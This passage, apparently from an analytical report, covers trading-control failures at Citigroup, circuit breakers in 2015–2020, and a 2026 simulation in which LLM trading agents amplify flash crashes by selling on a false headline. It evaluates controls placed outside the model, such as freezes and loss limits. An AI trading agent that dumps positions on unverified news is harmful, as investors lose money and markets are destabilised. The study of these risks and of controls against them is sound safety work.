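| Hard blocks on orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Final confirmation box | None |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | Stopped 7 orders worth $7 billion |
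| Automatic suspensions during trading | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Monitoring by two teams | None |
| Cancellation by the trader | Stopped the last 42 orders, with $24.6 billion still unsold |

Automatic controls blocked about 94% of the basket by value. The execution algorithm also limited the damage, because it was set to spread the sale over the rest of the day. In the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received.

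Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion, 24 times the intended amount, and lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The FCA says only that the sales coincided with this fall, but the timing strongly suggests they caused much of it.

Citigroup's hard blocks in London limited a single order to $2 billion but, unlike those in New York, did not limit the basket as a whole. The 291 orders that passed them averaged about $670 million. The New York desk had had a basket limit since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. Another hard block rejected orders larger than 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but only if they bypassed the execution algorithms. The FCA concluded that either a basket limit or a volume block that also covered orders sent to the algorithms would have stopped the entire basket.

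One automatic control was also too loose and suspended only eight orders. It stopped trading in a stock once the price had moved 15% from its level when the order arrived. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

The two monitoring teams did worse. One team, which was covering for absent colleagues, didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and its staff called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. The other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team reported the problem by e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale. The trader had found the mistake at 9:07, when a risk screen showed an $800 million short position instead of the expected $1.075 billion long one. It then took the trader several attempts to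 cancel the orders.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup introduced the missing $4 billion basket limit and extended the 95% volume limit. It also cut the single-order limit from $2 billion to $250 million and lowered the price threshold to 5%. The basket limit is still almost 70 times the sale the trader intended, so a smaller typing error could get past it, though the other limits might catch some of the orders and the execution algorithm would sell the rest more slowly.

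### What makes a limit work

The controls that worked at Citigroup blocked orders automatically. Warnings are easy to ignore when most are false alarms. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk had closed a similar warning box that was flagging a real software problem. According to the PRA, the trader explained that the box often appeared because of faulty data. Citigroup's internal auditors had warned a few months earlier that nobody was checking whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft warnings. One trader at Citigroup could override hundreds of soft warnings alone, whereas RTS 6 allows a firm to submit a blocked order only in exceptional cases, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has approved it.

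A limit should also be separate from the system it is meant to stop. Power Peg's counter was part of the same router and failed when Knight rearranged the code. Citigroup had a similar failure in May 2021. The bank had turned off a check in its order router because another system already performed it, and a software bug then disabled three more, including the check for duplicate orders. While handling one client's order, the router generated over a million child orders, at about 600 a second. Citigroup's monitoring teams didn't notice, because they relied on alerts from the disabled check. The exchange noticed, and Citigroup took another 18 minutes to stop the orders.

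A separate gateway that kept its own count of orders and trades could have caught both faults. Traders shouldn't be able to change its limits without someone else's approval. On another Citigroup system, traders changed the maximum trade size about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, though only 31 changes were increases.

The most important limit is on total exposure. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so no reasonable limit on the size of a single order would have caught them. The total has to include open orders, which Knight's position limits for its trading groups left out. It also has to add long and short positions together, because subtracting one from the other would have made Knight's $6.65 billion of unwanted positions look like $350 million.

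These limits have drawbacks. If a program stops halfway through a hedge, the firm remains exposed to the risk it was trying to reduce. A limit can also take a buyer out of the market at a bad time, as may have happened in 2010 when arbitrageurs apparently reached their risk limits. Limits set by a single firm do little about a crash caused by many programs that each stay within their own limits. They also don't stop a firm from deliberately placing a large, unwise order. The fund company in the flash crash wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, so it would probably have set any limit high enough to allow the sale.

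Enforcement cases are also a biased sample, because mistakes that a limit blocked seldom become public. The Knight and Citigroup cases are good evidence of how controls fail, but not of how many errors hard limits prevent or how many legitimate trades they delay.

### Recent reviews

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Testing was weaker, and some firms didn't seem to consider a wide range of market conditions. Some hadn't documented who was responsible for each control, and some compliance staff had a poor understanding of how the controls worked. The FCA asked two firms for formal assurances that they would make progress, according to its *Information on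 algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

This is fairly reassuring, but the sample was small and the review started from the firms' own assessments, and Knight's own assessment had also been favourable. However, the FCA also requested data and met the firms.

The 2022 crash in Nordic markets prompted EU supervisors to check pre-trade controls more broadly in 2024. Most firms had such controls, but ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes their practices as "often divergent and not always robust". It recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after changing its limits or kill switch, or after retraining a machine-learning component. Firms that use another company's algorithm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent. The non-binding guidance also warns that small adjustments can add up to a major untested change. At Knight,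 a single untested change to a counter went unnoticed for seven years.

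## Trading halts put to the test: 2015, 2016 and 2020

A firm's own order limits can't stop a fall that many firms cause together, so exchanges halt trading when prices move too far. A halt gives buyers time to arrive, as the five-second futures pause seems to have done in 2010. But traders know the rules and may hurry to sell before a halt begins, which pushes the price towards the threshold faster. Economists call this the magnet effect.

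### Two kinds of halt

Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all US shares and share options when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the US exchanges, FINRA and advisers from trading firms, describes how the thresholds changed. At first the exchanges set them as falls of a fixed number of points in the Dow. The lower threshold was 250 points, which was a 12% fall in 1988. The exchanges raised it to 350 points in January 1997. When the Dow fell that far in October, trading stopped for half an hour, although share prices had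 risen so much that the fall was only 4.5%. The exchanges switched to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30% in 1998. The Dow fell about 9% in the 2010 flash crash, too little for a halt, and the exchanges adopted the current thresholds two years later.

Single stocks have a moving price band, called Limit Up-Limit Down. The LULD Plan Participants' *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility*, an agreement among the exchanges and FINRA, sets out the steps:

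1. A central data processor averages the stock's trade prices over the past five minutes to get a reference price.
2. It sets a band a fixed percentage above and below the reference price. Exchanges must prevent trades outside the band.
3. If the lowest ask falls to the bottom of the band, or the highest bid rises to the top, the stock enters a "limit state". Trading continues, but only within the band.
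4. If traders don't fill or cancel all the orders at the limit within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading for five minutes.

For example, a stock with a reference price of $40 and a 5% band can trade between $38 and $42. In 2015 the band was twice as wide during the first 15 and last 25 minutes of the trading day.

Because the band follows the average, it stops sudden falls but not slow ones. When a stock falls steadily, its five-minute average is roughly the price two and a half minutes earlier. The price therefore reaches the bottom of a 5% band only if it falls by at least about 2% a minute. A stock that lost 1% a minute could fall 45% in an hour without a pause. If the whole market fell at that rate, the circuit breaker would halt trading after about seven minutes.

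### 24 August 2015

Exchange-traded products are funds and notes that trade like stocks. Market makers keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper, the fund or its holdings, and selling the other. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, pointed out in a speech that they can do this only if they know what the holdings are worth (Markets Media, *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks*, 2016).

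On Monday 24 August 2015, S&P 500 futures fell to their 5% limit before the open, and trading in them paused from 9:25 to 9:30. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) used a partly manual opening process on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. Other exchanges were already trading those shares, but there were few orders. According to an SEC staff summary reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, displayed orders for exchange-traded products were more than 90% below normal in the first minutes, while trading volume in most of them was at least five times normal.

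Price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, while 80% of all exchange-traded products had none. The affected products averaged more than three five-minute pauses each, which kept them out of the market for an average of at least 16 minutes.

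Each pause also made other securities harder to price. A market maker who buys an underpriced fund normally sells the fund's holdings, or a similar fund, to protect against a fall in the market. If trading in those has stopped, the market maker can't offset the risk and will offer a lower price or make no offer.

A price band can also slow a recovery, because a rise to the top of the band triggers a pause just as a fall to the bottom does. Suppose a fund worth $50 briefly trades at $40, which pulls its five-minute average down to $42. Under the 10% band in force at the open, it can't trade above $46.20, so buyers willing to pay $50 trigger another pause.

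The next problem was reopening trading. After five minutes, the listing exchange tried to hold an auction, but the auction price had to fall within narrow limits around the last trade price. If the orders balanced outside those limits, the pause continued. After ten minutes, other exchanges could resume trading without the auction, using a price band based on the reference price from before the pause. NYSE Arca, which listed many of these funds, conceded in a Federal Register filing (2015) that its auction limits had been too narrow. The fund industry body ICI also concluded that the rules had worked for halting trading but not for restarting it.

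Late openings can't explain all of the volatility. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, although all Nasdaq-listed stocks had opened on time. The shortage of orders probably caused much of that fund's volatility.

The published S&P 500 understated the market's fall, so it didn't trigger the market-wide circuit breaker. S&P Dow Jones Indices used Friday's closing prices for NYSE stocks that hadn't opened yet, and the index never showed a drop of more than 5.2%. SPY, a fund that tracks the index, was down 7.8% at its low, and its holdings were down 8%. With up-to-date prices, trading in the funds and their holdings would have stopped together for 15 minutes. It's uncertain whether a halt would have helped, since SPY was back above its opening price by 9:40 without one.

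### What the exchanges changed

S&P Dow Jones Indices began using prices from all exchanges to calculate the index. The exchanges also rewrote the reopening rules, as described in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2016). Trading in a paused stock can't resume anywhere until the listing exchange reopens it. If the reopening auction would leave market orders unfilled or produce a price outside its limits, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and widens the limits in the direction of the buying or selling pressure.

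Suppose a stock with a price band of $38 to $42 pauses at the bottom of the band. The first auction can set any price from $36.10 to $42. Each extension lowers the bottom limit by another $1.90, or 5% of $38. If buyers will pay only $30, the stock can reopen after 20 minutes, when the limit reaches $28.50. The new rules therefore lengthen the wait when a stock really has lost much of its value, but it reopens at a price that buyers and sellers accept.

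Firms also can't ask the exchange to cancel a trade from a reopening auction as an error. That removes a risk buyers faced in the 2010 flash crash, when an exchange might cancel a purchase made at a low price. The SEC approved the main change in January 2017, according to the Federal Register (2017).

### China's two thresholds

After sharp stock market falls in 2015, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that the index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the rule's first day, hitting the second only seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both again, and the session was over within 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

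The US had a similar experience in October 1997, when its thresholds were also close together and the second one closed the market.

| | First halt | Next threshold | Further fall needed | Time from reopening to next halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5%, for 30 minutes | 7.1%, closed for the day | 2.7% | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5%, for 15 minutes | 7%, closed for the day | 2.1% | 7 minutes |
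| US, March 2020 | 7%, for 15 minutes | 13%, for 15 minutes | 6.5% | Never reached |

A narrow gap between the two thresholds makes an early close much more likely. Suppose news moves the index at random, with a typical swing of 3% over the rest of the day. The index is then about twice as likely to touch a given lower level at some point as to end the day below it. If it reopened at the first threshold, it would have a 48% chance of reaching the second under China's thresholds and a 3% chance under the US thresholds of 2020.

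An investor who expects to gain $1 by waiting if the market stays open, and to lose $4 if it closes, should wait only if the chance of a close is below 20%. This investor would therefore sell immediately in China but wait in the US. The sale lowers the index a little, which makes a close more likely and gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell. A rush to sell can therefore start without any new information about companies.

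The evidence from China fits this account but doesn't prove it. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied both days and the spillovers between China's two classes of shares. They found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price discovery, the process by which trading brings prices into line with information. In 2016, an advisory subcommittee to the SEC also cited evidence that Chinese investors sold faster as the market's fall approached 7%. But China had only two such days, and investors may have had other reasons to sell on both.

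### How a threshold can attract the price

In the best-known theory of the magnet effect, by Chen and colleagues, the effect can arise without panic or a shortage of buyers. The 2017 draft assumes a smoothly working market with two groups of investors who disagree about how fast company dividends will grow. The effect then develops in four steps.

1. While the market is open, the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. The price is roughly an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth.
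2. If the market closes, the optimists can't sell. An investor with borrowed money could then lose everything, so at the threshold the optimists refuse to hold any debt.
3. The pessimists must therefore hold more shares, and they will do so only at a price that matches their own valuation. At the threshold, only the pessimists' view counts.
4. The optimists foresee this and start selling earlier, as the price approaches the threshold. Their sales lower the price further and make a halt more likely.

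Suppose optimists think a share is worth $110 and pessimists think it is worth $90. If the optimists own 80% of the wealth, the price is about $106. Near the threshold it has to move towards $90, a fall of $16 unrelated to dividends. If the optimists own only half of the wealth, the price starts at about $100 and the extra fall is $10. The effect is stronger when pessimists own less of the wealth, which surprised the researchers.

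The magnet effect is negligible when the price is far from the threshold and grows as the price gets closer. It disappears when the price has almost reached the threshold, because a halt is then almost certain with or without the effect. A regulator who sets a threshold using data from before the circuit breaker existed will underestimate how often the market will reach it, and may set it too tight.

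In the model, circuit breakers do make very large daily price ranges less likely, which could prevent some forced sales by investors who trade with borrowed money. But they also make medium-sized ranges more likely and prices more volatile from minute to minute.

The 2017 draft of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* concluded that a circuit breaker makes investors worse off overall, because it stops them from sharing risk. The published version (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) allows for either result. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), the result depends on how much trading serves to share risk and how much is irrational speculation. A halt hurts investors who need to reduce a risk, but it may save those with mistaken beliefs from a bad bet.

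The draft's model leaves out the main argument for halts, which is that buyers are sometimes temporarily absent. It also keeps the market closed once the threshold is reached, which is closer to China's 7% rule than to a 15-minute pause. By contrast, *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares selling spirals to bank runs, because investors sell when they expect others to sell, and describes circuit breakers as the standard tool for containing such spirals. Both accounts can be true, since a halt may interrupt one rush to sell while the threshold encourages another.

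### March 2020

The current US thresholds had their first real test in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic reached the US. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days that month, and each time trading halted for 15 minutes. The table follows the MWCB Working Group's timeline, with all falls measured from the previous close.

| Date | Before the halt | Halt began | After trading resumed | Day's low | Close |
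|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Futures hit their 5% limit overnight | 9:34 a.m. | Prices rose, then fell again | -8.0% | -7.6% |
| 12 March | Futures hit their limit overnight | 9:35 a.m. | Prices rose somewhat, then fell again | -9.6% | -9.5% |
| 16 March | Futures hit their limit overnight | 9:30 a.m., one second after the open | Prices opened lower, recovered, then fell late in the day | -12.2% | -12.0% |
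| 18 March | Shares slid for two hours | 12:56 p.m. | Prices fell further, then rallied | -9.8% | -5.2% |

The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Price quotes were unusually volatile on all four days, but soon after each reopening their volatility fell to about the level of other days that spring. All S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. On the three days with early halts, the combined volume in the opening and reopening auctions was about the same as in normal opening auctions in January, so the halts didn't drive buyers and sellers away. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, also found that on average returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed.

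These findings are encouraging but don't show what would have happened without a halt. Trading is normally most volatile just after the open, when three of the four halts came, so it would probably have calmed down on those days anyway. Exchanges and their industry group also benefit if their own rules are judged favourably. Hui Chen, who helped develop the magnet-effect theory, asked in an interview with MIT Sloan whether so many pauses were necessary during a major shock to the economy.

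The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March the index fell 6.1%, stopping short of the 7% threshold. On 16 March it fell 12.2% without reaching 13%. On the other three halt days it bottomed out between 8% and 10% down, which suggests that investors, rather than the rules, set the level it was moving towards. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which the index never came near.

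The 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, reports that its data support the model's predictions. The two results conflict less than they seem. Under the theory, volatility and trading increase near a threshold and a halt becomes more likely, but not every close approach ends in one. Two near misses are therefore weak evidence against it. The 7% halts also offered little chance to see the effect, because on three mornings most of the fall had happened before the market opened. The index approached the threshold gradually during the day only on 18 March.

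South Korea may now provide a better test. Trading there halts for 20 minutes when the main share index falls 8%. The halt on 29 July 2026, during a sell-off in technology shares, was the eighth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). It started at 12:31 p.m., well into the trading day. Both main share indexes reached the threshold on 15 October, according to Xinhua's *South Korea's KOSPI, KOSDAQ trigger circuit breaker after plunging over 8 pct* (2026). Researchers could compare trading just before these halts with trading on days when prices fell nearly as far.

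### Spacing, length, coverage and reopening

China's rules had both a narrow gap between thresholds and a second halt that lasted the rest of the day, so we can't tell from a comparison with the US which did more harm. The two probably reinforced each other, because the narrow gap made the second halt more likely and the halt's length made it worse for traders who were caught in it. A trader who needs cash for a margin call can usually wait 15 minutes, but perhaps not until the next morning.

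US exchanges have shortened their trading halts. In 1988 a halt lasted one or two hours, and in 1996 the exchanges cut these times to 30 minutes and one hour because computers had made it easier to match large numbers of orders. A halt still has to last long enough for buyers to learn what has happened and place orders. A five-second halt may have been enough in 2010, when prices recovered quickly, but it would have done little to help investors assess the pandemic in 2020.

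Trading halts covered the market much better in March 2020 than in August 2015. The circuit breakers stopped trading in over 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 options at nearly the same time, so traders didn't have to value a fund while its holdings were halted. But CME staff halted futures by hand about a minute after the shares, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. The 5% limit on overnight moves in futures had also hidden how far prices were likely to fall at the open. CME later widened it to 7%, the same as the threshold for the first halt in shares.

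Whether a pause covers all linked markets matters less when it is very short. The five-second pause in 2010 covered only futures, yet prices turned around, perhaps because prices in the other markets had little time to diverge. Pausing one security or market on its own for five minutes or more, as happened in August 2015, leaves traders in linked markets without a price they need.

Traders need some idea of the new price when a market reopens. Since October 2020, futures have resumed trading five minutes before shares after a 7% or 13% halt, which gives share traders a recent price to work from. Some evidence also supports the auction rules introduced after August 2015. In March 2020, NYSE Arca and Cboe extended the halt and widened the price limits when buy and sell orders in a fund's reopening auction couldn't be balanced, but Nasdaq didn't. Funds covered by the new procedure were less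 likely to hit a price-band pause in the half hour after reopening. The comparison is imperfect because the exchanges list different funds, but Nasdaq has since adopted the same approach.

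## LLM trading agents in a simulated crash

An engineer can read the rule of an execution algorithm or a leveraged fund and work out what it will do when prices fall. An AI agent chooses and carries out actions itself using a learned model, so it has no such rule to read. Many new trading agents use a large language model (LLM), which reads prices and news as text and writes an order. The practical way to learn how one behaves in a crash is to show it a falling price and record its response. Wang and Saxena (2026) tested three LLMs like this in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents responded the same way.

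### How three models handled 300 shares

The models were OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna (Luna), DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash (DeepSeek) and Google's gemini-3.5-flash (Gemini). Each managed 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase or ExxonMobil and had to buy, sell or hold. The prompt gave recent prices, the change over the past five minutes and the profit or loss so far. Wang and Saxena tested nine price changes from -6% to +6%, each with a new position and with one already down 3%. Half of the prompts also included a headline, an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Each model answered each of the 108 resulting situations three times.

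With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When they sold, they almost always sold the whole position. Without the headline, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if the position was new, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

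DeepSeek and Luna also sold in most cases when the headline was a profit warning or the chief executive's resignation. A longer prompt, with analysts' summaries and a risk manager who urged caution, didn't change this. The same prompt without a headline led to a sale in only 4 or 5 of 27 cases.

Selling on bad news can be sensible if the news is true, so the researchers also tested the models on four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. All three models sold everything on a fake press release from 2000. Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions on a false Associated Press tweet from 2013 and a false report of a Pentagon explosion in 2023, usually because the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the 2013 tweet named Barack Obama, and in most of the others it identified the old hoax. When "the President" replaced his name, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. Tests on famous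 past events can therefore make a model look more careful than it is.

### The simulated market

The simulation covers one hour of trading in a single stock, second by second. The stock's underlying value is always $100. In calm conditions, each share of net selling lowers the price by $0.0004, and this effect grows up to fivefold when the past minute has been volatile. Random noise moves the price up or down by about a cent each second. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, and sell when it is above.

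A steady seller pushes the price down until the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells. The fall in dollars is then roughly the number of shares sold per second divided by 80. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so it should lower the price by $2.50, close to the simulated fall of 2.6%.

Three shocks can arrive after ten minutes:

| Shock | What happens | Fall without agents |
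|---|---|---|
| False headline | The report of an SEC investigation reaches 14 in 15 agents on average | 0.1% |
| Sell program | Someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% |
| Outside crash | Someone sells 220,000 shares over five minutes | 9.2% |

Each agent managed 300 shares for one investor and made a decision every 240 seconds, about as long as TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, takes to make one. The agents acted at different times within each 240-second interval. In most runs, they bought and sold with the probabilities measured in the first test instead of calling an LLM. Wang and Saxena interpolated the probabilities for price changes between those they had tested.

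A check of this shortcut let Luna make more than 10,000 live decisions after the headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, the same as with the shortcut. The check is less informative about selling caused by falling prices alone, because Luna doesn't sell for that reason.

The researchers ran each setting 50 times and used the same random noise across settings, so that differences came from the agents and controls. They counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

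### One false headline

| DeepSeek agents | Shares they hold | Runs that crash after the headline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 2% |
| 150 | 45,000 | 30% |
| 200 | 60,000 | 92% |
| 300 | 90,000 | 100% |

The results for Luna and Gemini were within eight percentage points of these. The market absorbed the sell program with a 2.6% fall. The 200 agents held only half as many shares as the program, but they sold within four minutes instead of ten.

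The average rate of selling explains only part of the crash. If 14 in 15 of the 200 agents sell, they sell about 233 shares a second on average, which should lower the price by only 2.9%. The rest of the fall probably comes from several agents selling within a few seconds of each other. Each agent sells its 300 shares in one order, which lowers the price by 12 cents in calm conditions and by 60 cents when liquidity is thinnest, so a cluster of orders can push the price far below its average path. Two of the paper's variations support this explanation. The 200 agents never caused a crash when liquidity stayed constant, or when each agent split its sale into four smaller orders.

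With 400 agents, average selling is enough to lower the price by 5.8%, and bunched selling increases the average maximum fall to 9.6%. In one such run, the price stayed at $100 until the first orders arrived four minutes after the headline, then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. The agents' investors ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had held their shares. With 800 agents, they ended up 10.5% worse off.

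### Making another crash worse

In the sell program and the outside crash, agents saw no news and responded only to prices. Luna agents had no effect on either. DeepSeek agents turned the sell program's 2.6% fall into a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 agents and in 94% with 300. Gemini agents did some buying as the price fell, and it took 600 of them to cause a crash in 58% of runs.

DeepSeek agents also deepened the outside crash, especially when they decided faster.

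| DeepSeek agents | Time between decisions | Mean deepest fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.2% |
| 200 | 240 seconds | 13.8% |
| 400 | 240 seconds | 17.3% |
| 800 | 240 seconds | 23.7% |
| 400 | 120 seconds | 24.6% |
| 400 | 60 seconds | 35.9% |

Four hundred fast agents did more damage than 800 slow ones, although they held half as many shares. If all 400 sell within one minute, they sell 2,000 shares a second instead of 500, and the value traders can't keep up. A faster LLM would therefore make this market less stable unless the agents also sold less.

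Each probability comes from only nine answers, so Wang and Saxena redrew those answers at random 30 times to see how much the results could vary. In most of these trials, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the outside crash to between 15.8% and 18.1%, so that result is fairly reliable. The results for the milder sell program are much less certain. The share of runs that crashed ranged from 40% to 100% with 300 DeepSeek agents and from 0% to 100% with 800 Gemini agents.

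### Four controls

The table shows the mean deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | False headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Rule-based freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit that halts the agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange's price band | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| No agents, for comparison | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

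The freeze is a simple program outside the LLM. If the price falls within a minute by more than three times the usual one-minute move, the program blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes. Under the model's noise setting, this threshold is only about 15 to 25 cents, so one or two agents' sales can reach it, and the freeze starts before most of the other orders arrive.

Such a low threshold also causes false halts. In an hour without a shock, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, which could block the Gemini agents' trading for 24 minutes. Raising the threshold from three to five times the usual move reduced false halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Together with the loss limit, the looser freeze still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of its size without agents.

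Wang and Saxena gave every agent the freeze. In headline runs, 200 agents with no controls crashed the market 92% of the time. If only half of the 400 agents had the freeze, the other half should have much the same effect, because frozen agents don't trade. An investor who installs a freeze therefore gets little protection from other people's agents.

The loss limit also works outside the LLM. It stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position, or about $900, and caps its holdings at 300 shares. This worked well when prices fell first, because agents reached the limit before most of them sold. It worked less well after the headline, when many agents sold before they had lost anything, and 6% of runs still crashed.

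Requiring a second source for news, by contrast, stopped the agents from acting on the false headline but did nothing about sales triggered by prices. The check also has to work for nearly all agents. When it failed for a random quarter of 800 agents, for instance because a second outlet had copied the first, the market still crashed in 80% to 100% of runs.

The exchange's price band was the weakest control after the headline. It was simulated on the US rule for single stocks, with a 5% band, and never paused trading in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' sales arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average price that sets the band fell along with the market price. The band still reduced the fall from 9.6% to 8.2%, so the price must have reached the edge of the band at times without staying there for the 15 seconds that trigger a pause.

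The band did better in the outside crash, where it paused trading about twice per run and removed just over half of the damage the agents added. The simulation may also understate the value of pauses, because real pauses give absent buyers time to return, while the simulated value traders never leave.

### Halting or selling at a loss limit

An agent's response to reaching its loss limit matters more than where the limit is set. Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop-loss, which sells the position at the same 3% loss. With the stop-loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks.

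Suppose 400 agents holding a total of 120,000 shares all bought at $100, and their stop-losses trigger at about $97. Even in calm conditions, selling that many shares almost at once would lower the price by $48, and thin liquidity would make the fall larger. At $97 the value traders buy only 240 shares a second, so they can't slow the fall much. Each sale also triggers stop-losses set slightly lower. In terms of the loop gain from the first section, a stop-loss makes k, the shares sold per dollar of decline, extremely large, while a halt sets k to zero.

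The 450 shocks consist of 50 runs for each combination of three models and three kinds of shock. The 50 runs without a collapse may well be those that combined Luna with the sell program, because Luna doesn't sell on price and a 2.6% fall wouldn't reach the 3% trigger.

The freeze could not prevent these collapses because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. With both the freeze and the stop-loss in place, the price collapsed in all 150 runs of the outside crash. Adding a stop-loss as an extra safety measure could therefore undo the protection that the freeze provides on its own.

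Halting leaves the investor with shares that may keep falling. In a test of this risk, the share's true value was lowered by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price settled almost exactly at the new value. Halting was better even though the bad news was true, because the market adjusted to it before most agents could have sold.

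That result covers a single drop, after which the share's value stays constant. If the value kept falling for days, an investor whose agent had stopped would lose more than one who sold early. The simulated investors also own their shares outright. If an investor had borrowed to buy shares, the broker could sell them to meet a margin call even after the investor halted the agent. Crypto exchanges made similar forced sales automatically in October 2025.

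### Different clocks, smaller orders and mixed models

Wang and Saxena also tried making the agents less alike or their orders smaller. The table shows results for DeepSeek agents, except in the row with three models.

| Variation | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Outside crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Each agent has its own decision cycle, 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
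| Each sale split into two orders | 13–17% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% | 11.2% |
| Three models mixed equally | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |

Varying the decision cycles helped most after the headline, but 600 agents still caused a crash in 97% of runs. The new cycles averaged 330 seconds instead of 240, so some of the benefit may come from slower decisions rather than from the variation. Splitting orders reduced bunching enough to protect the market from 200 agents but not from 400.

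Mixing the three models barely helped after the headline, because all three usually sell on bad news. It did help in the outside crash, where Luna agents held their shares. Using several models therefore reduces the danger only when they respond differently to the same event.

One added sentence in the prompt gave each agent one of five investor types, such as a conservative retiree or a momentum trader, who buys rising shares and sells falling ones. Fewer agents sold after the headline, because value investors and long-term savers held their shares. But the momentum traders made Luna agents more likely to cause a flash crash. In the original setting, Luna agents never turned the sell program into a flash crash, but with the five types, groups of 400 did so in every run.

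Such sensitivity also appears outside markets. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ferrara, 2026) reports on agents that play a repeated game in which they can cooperate or betray each other. Minor changes in the prompt shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, and the change that caused this shift in one model moved another model's rate by only 1 point. The percentages for Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini probably hold only for these models and similar prompts. The freeze is probably more dependable because it responds only to prices, whatever the reason for a sale.

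### A thin market with reliable buyers

The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends on the depth of the market. In the simulation, selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. The stock in Almgren and Chriss's test case trades 5 million shares a day, and the square-root law predicts that the same sale would lower its price by only about 0.3%. The simulated share therefore resembles a thinly traded stock.

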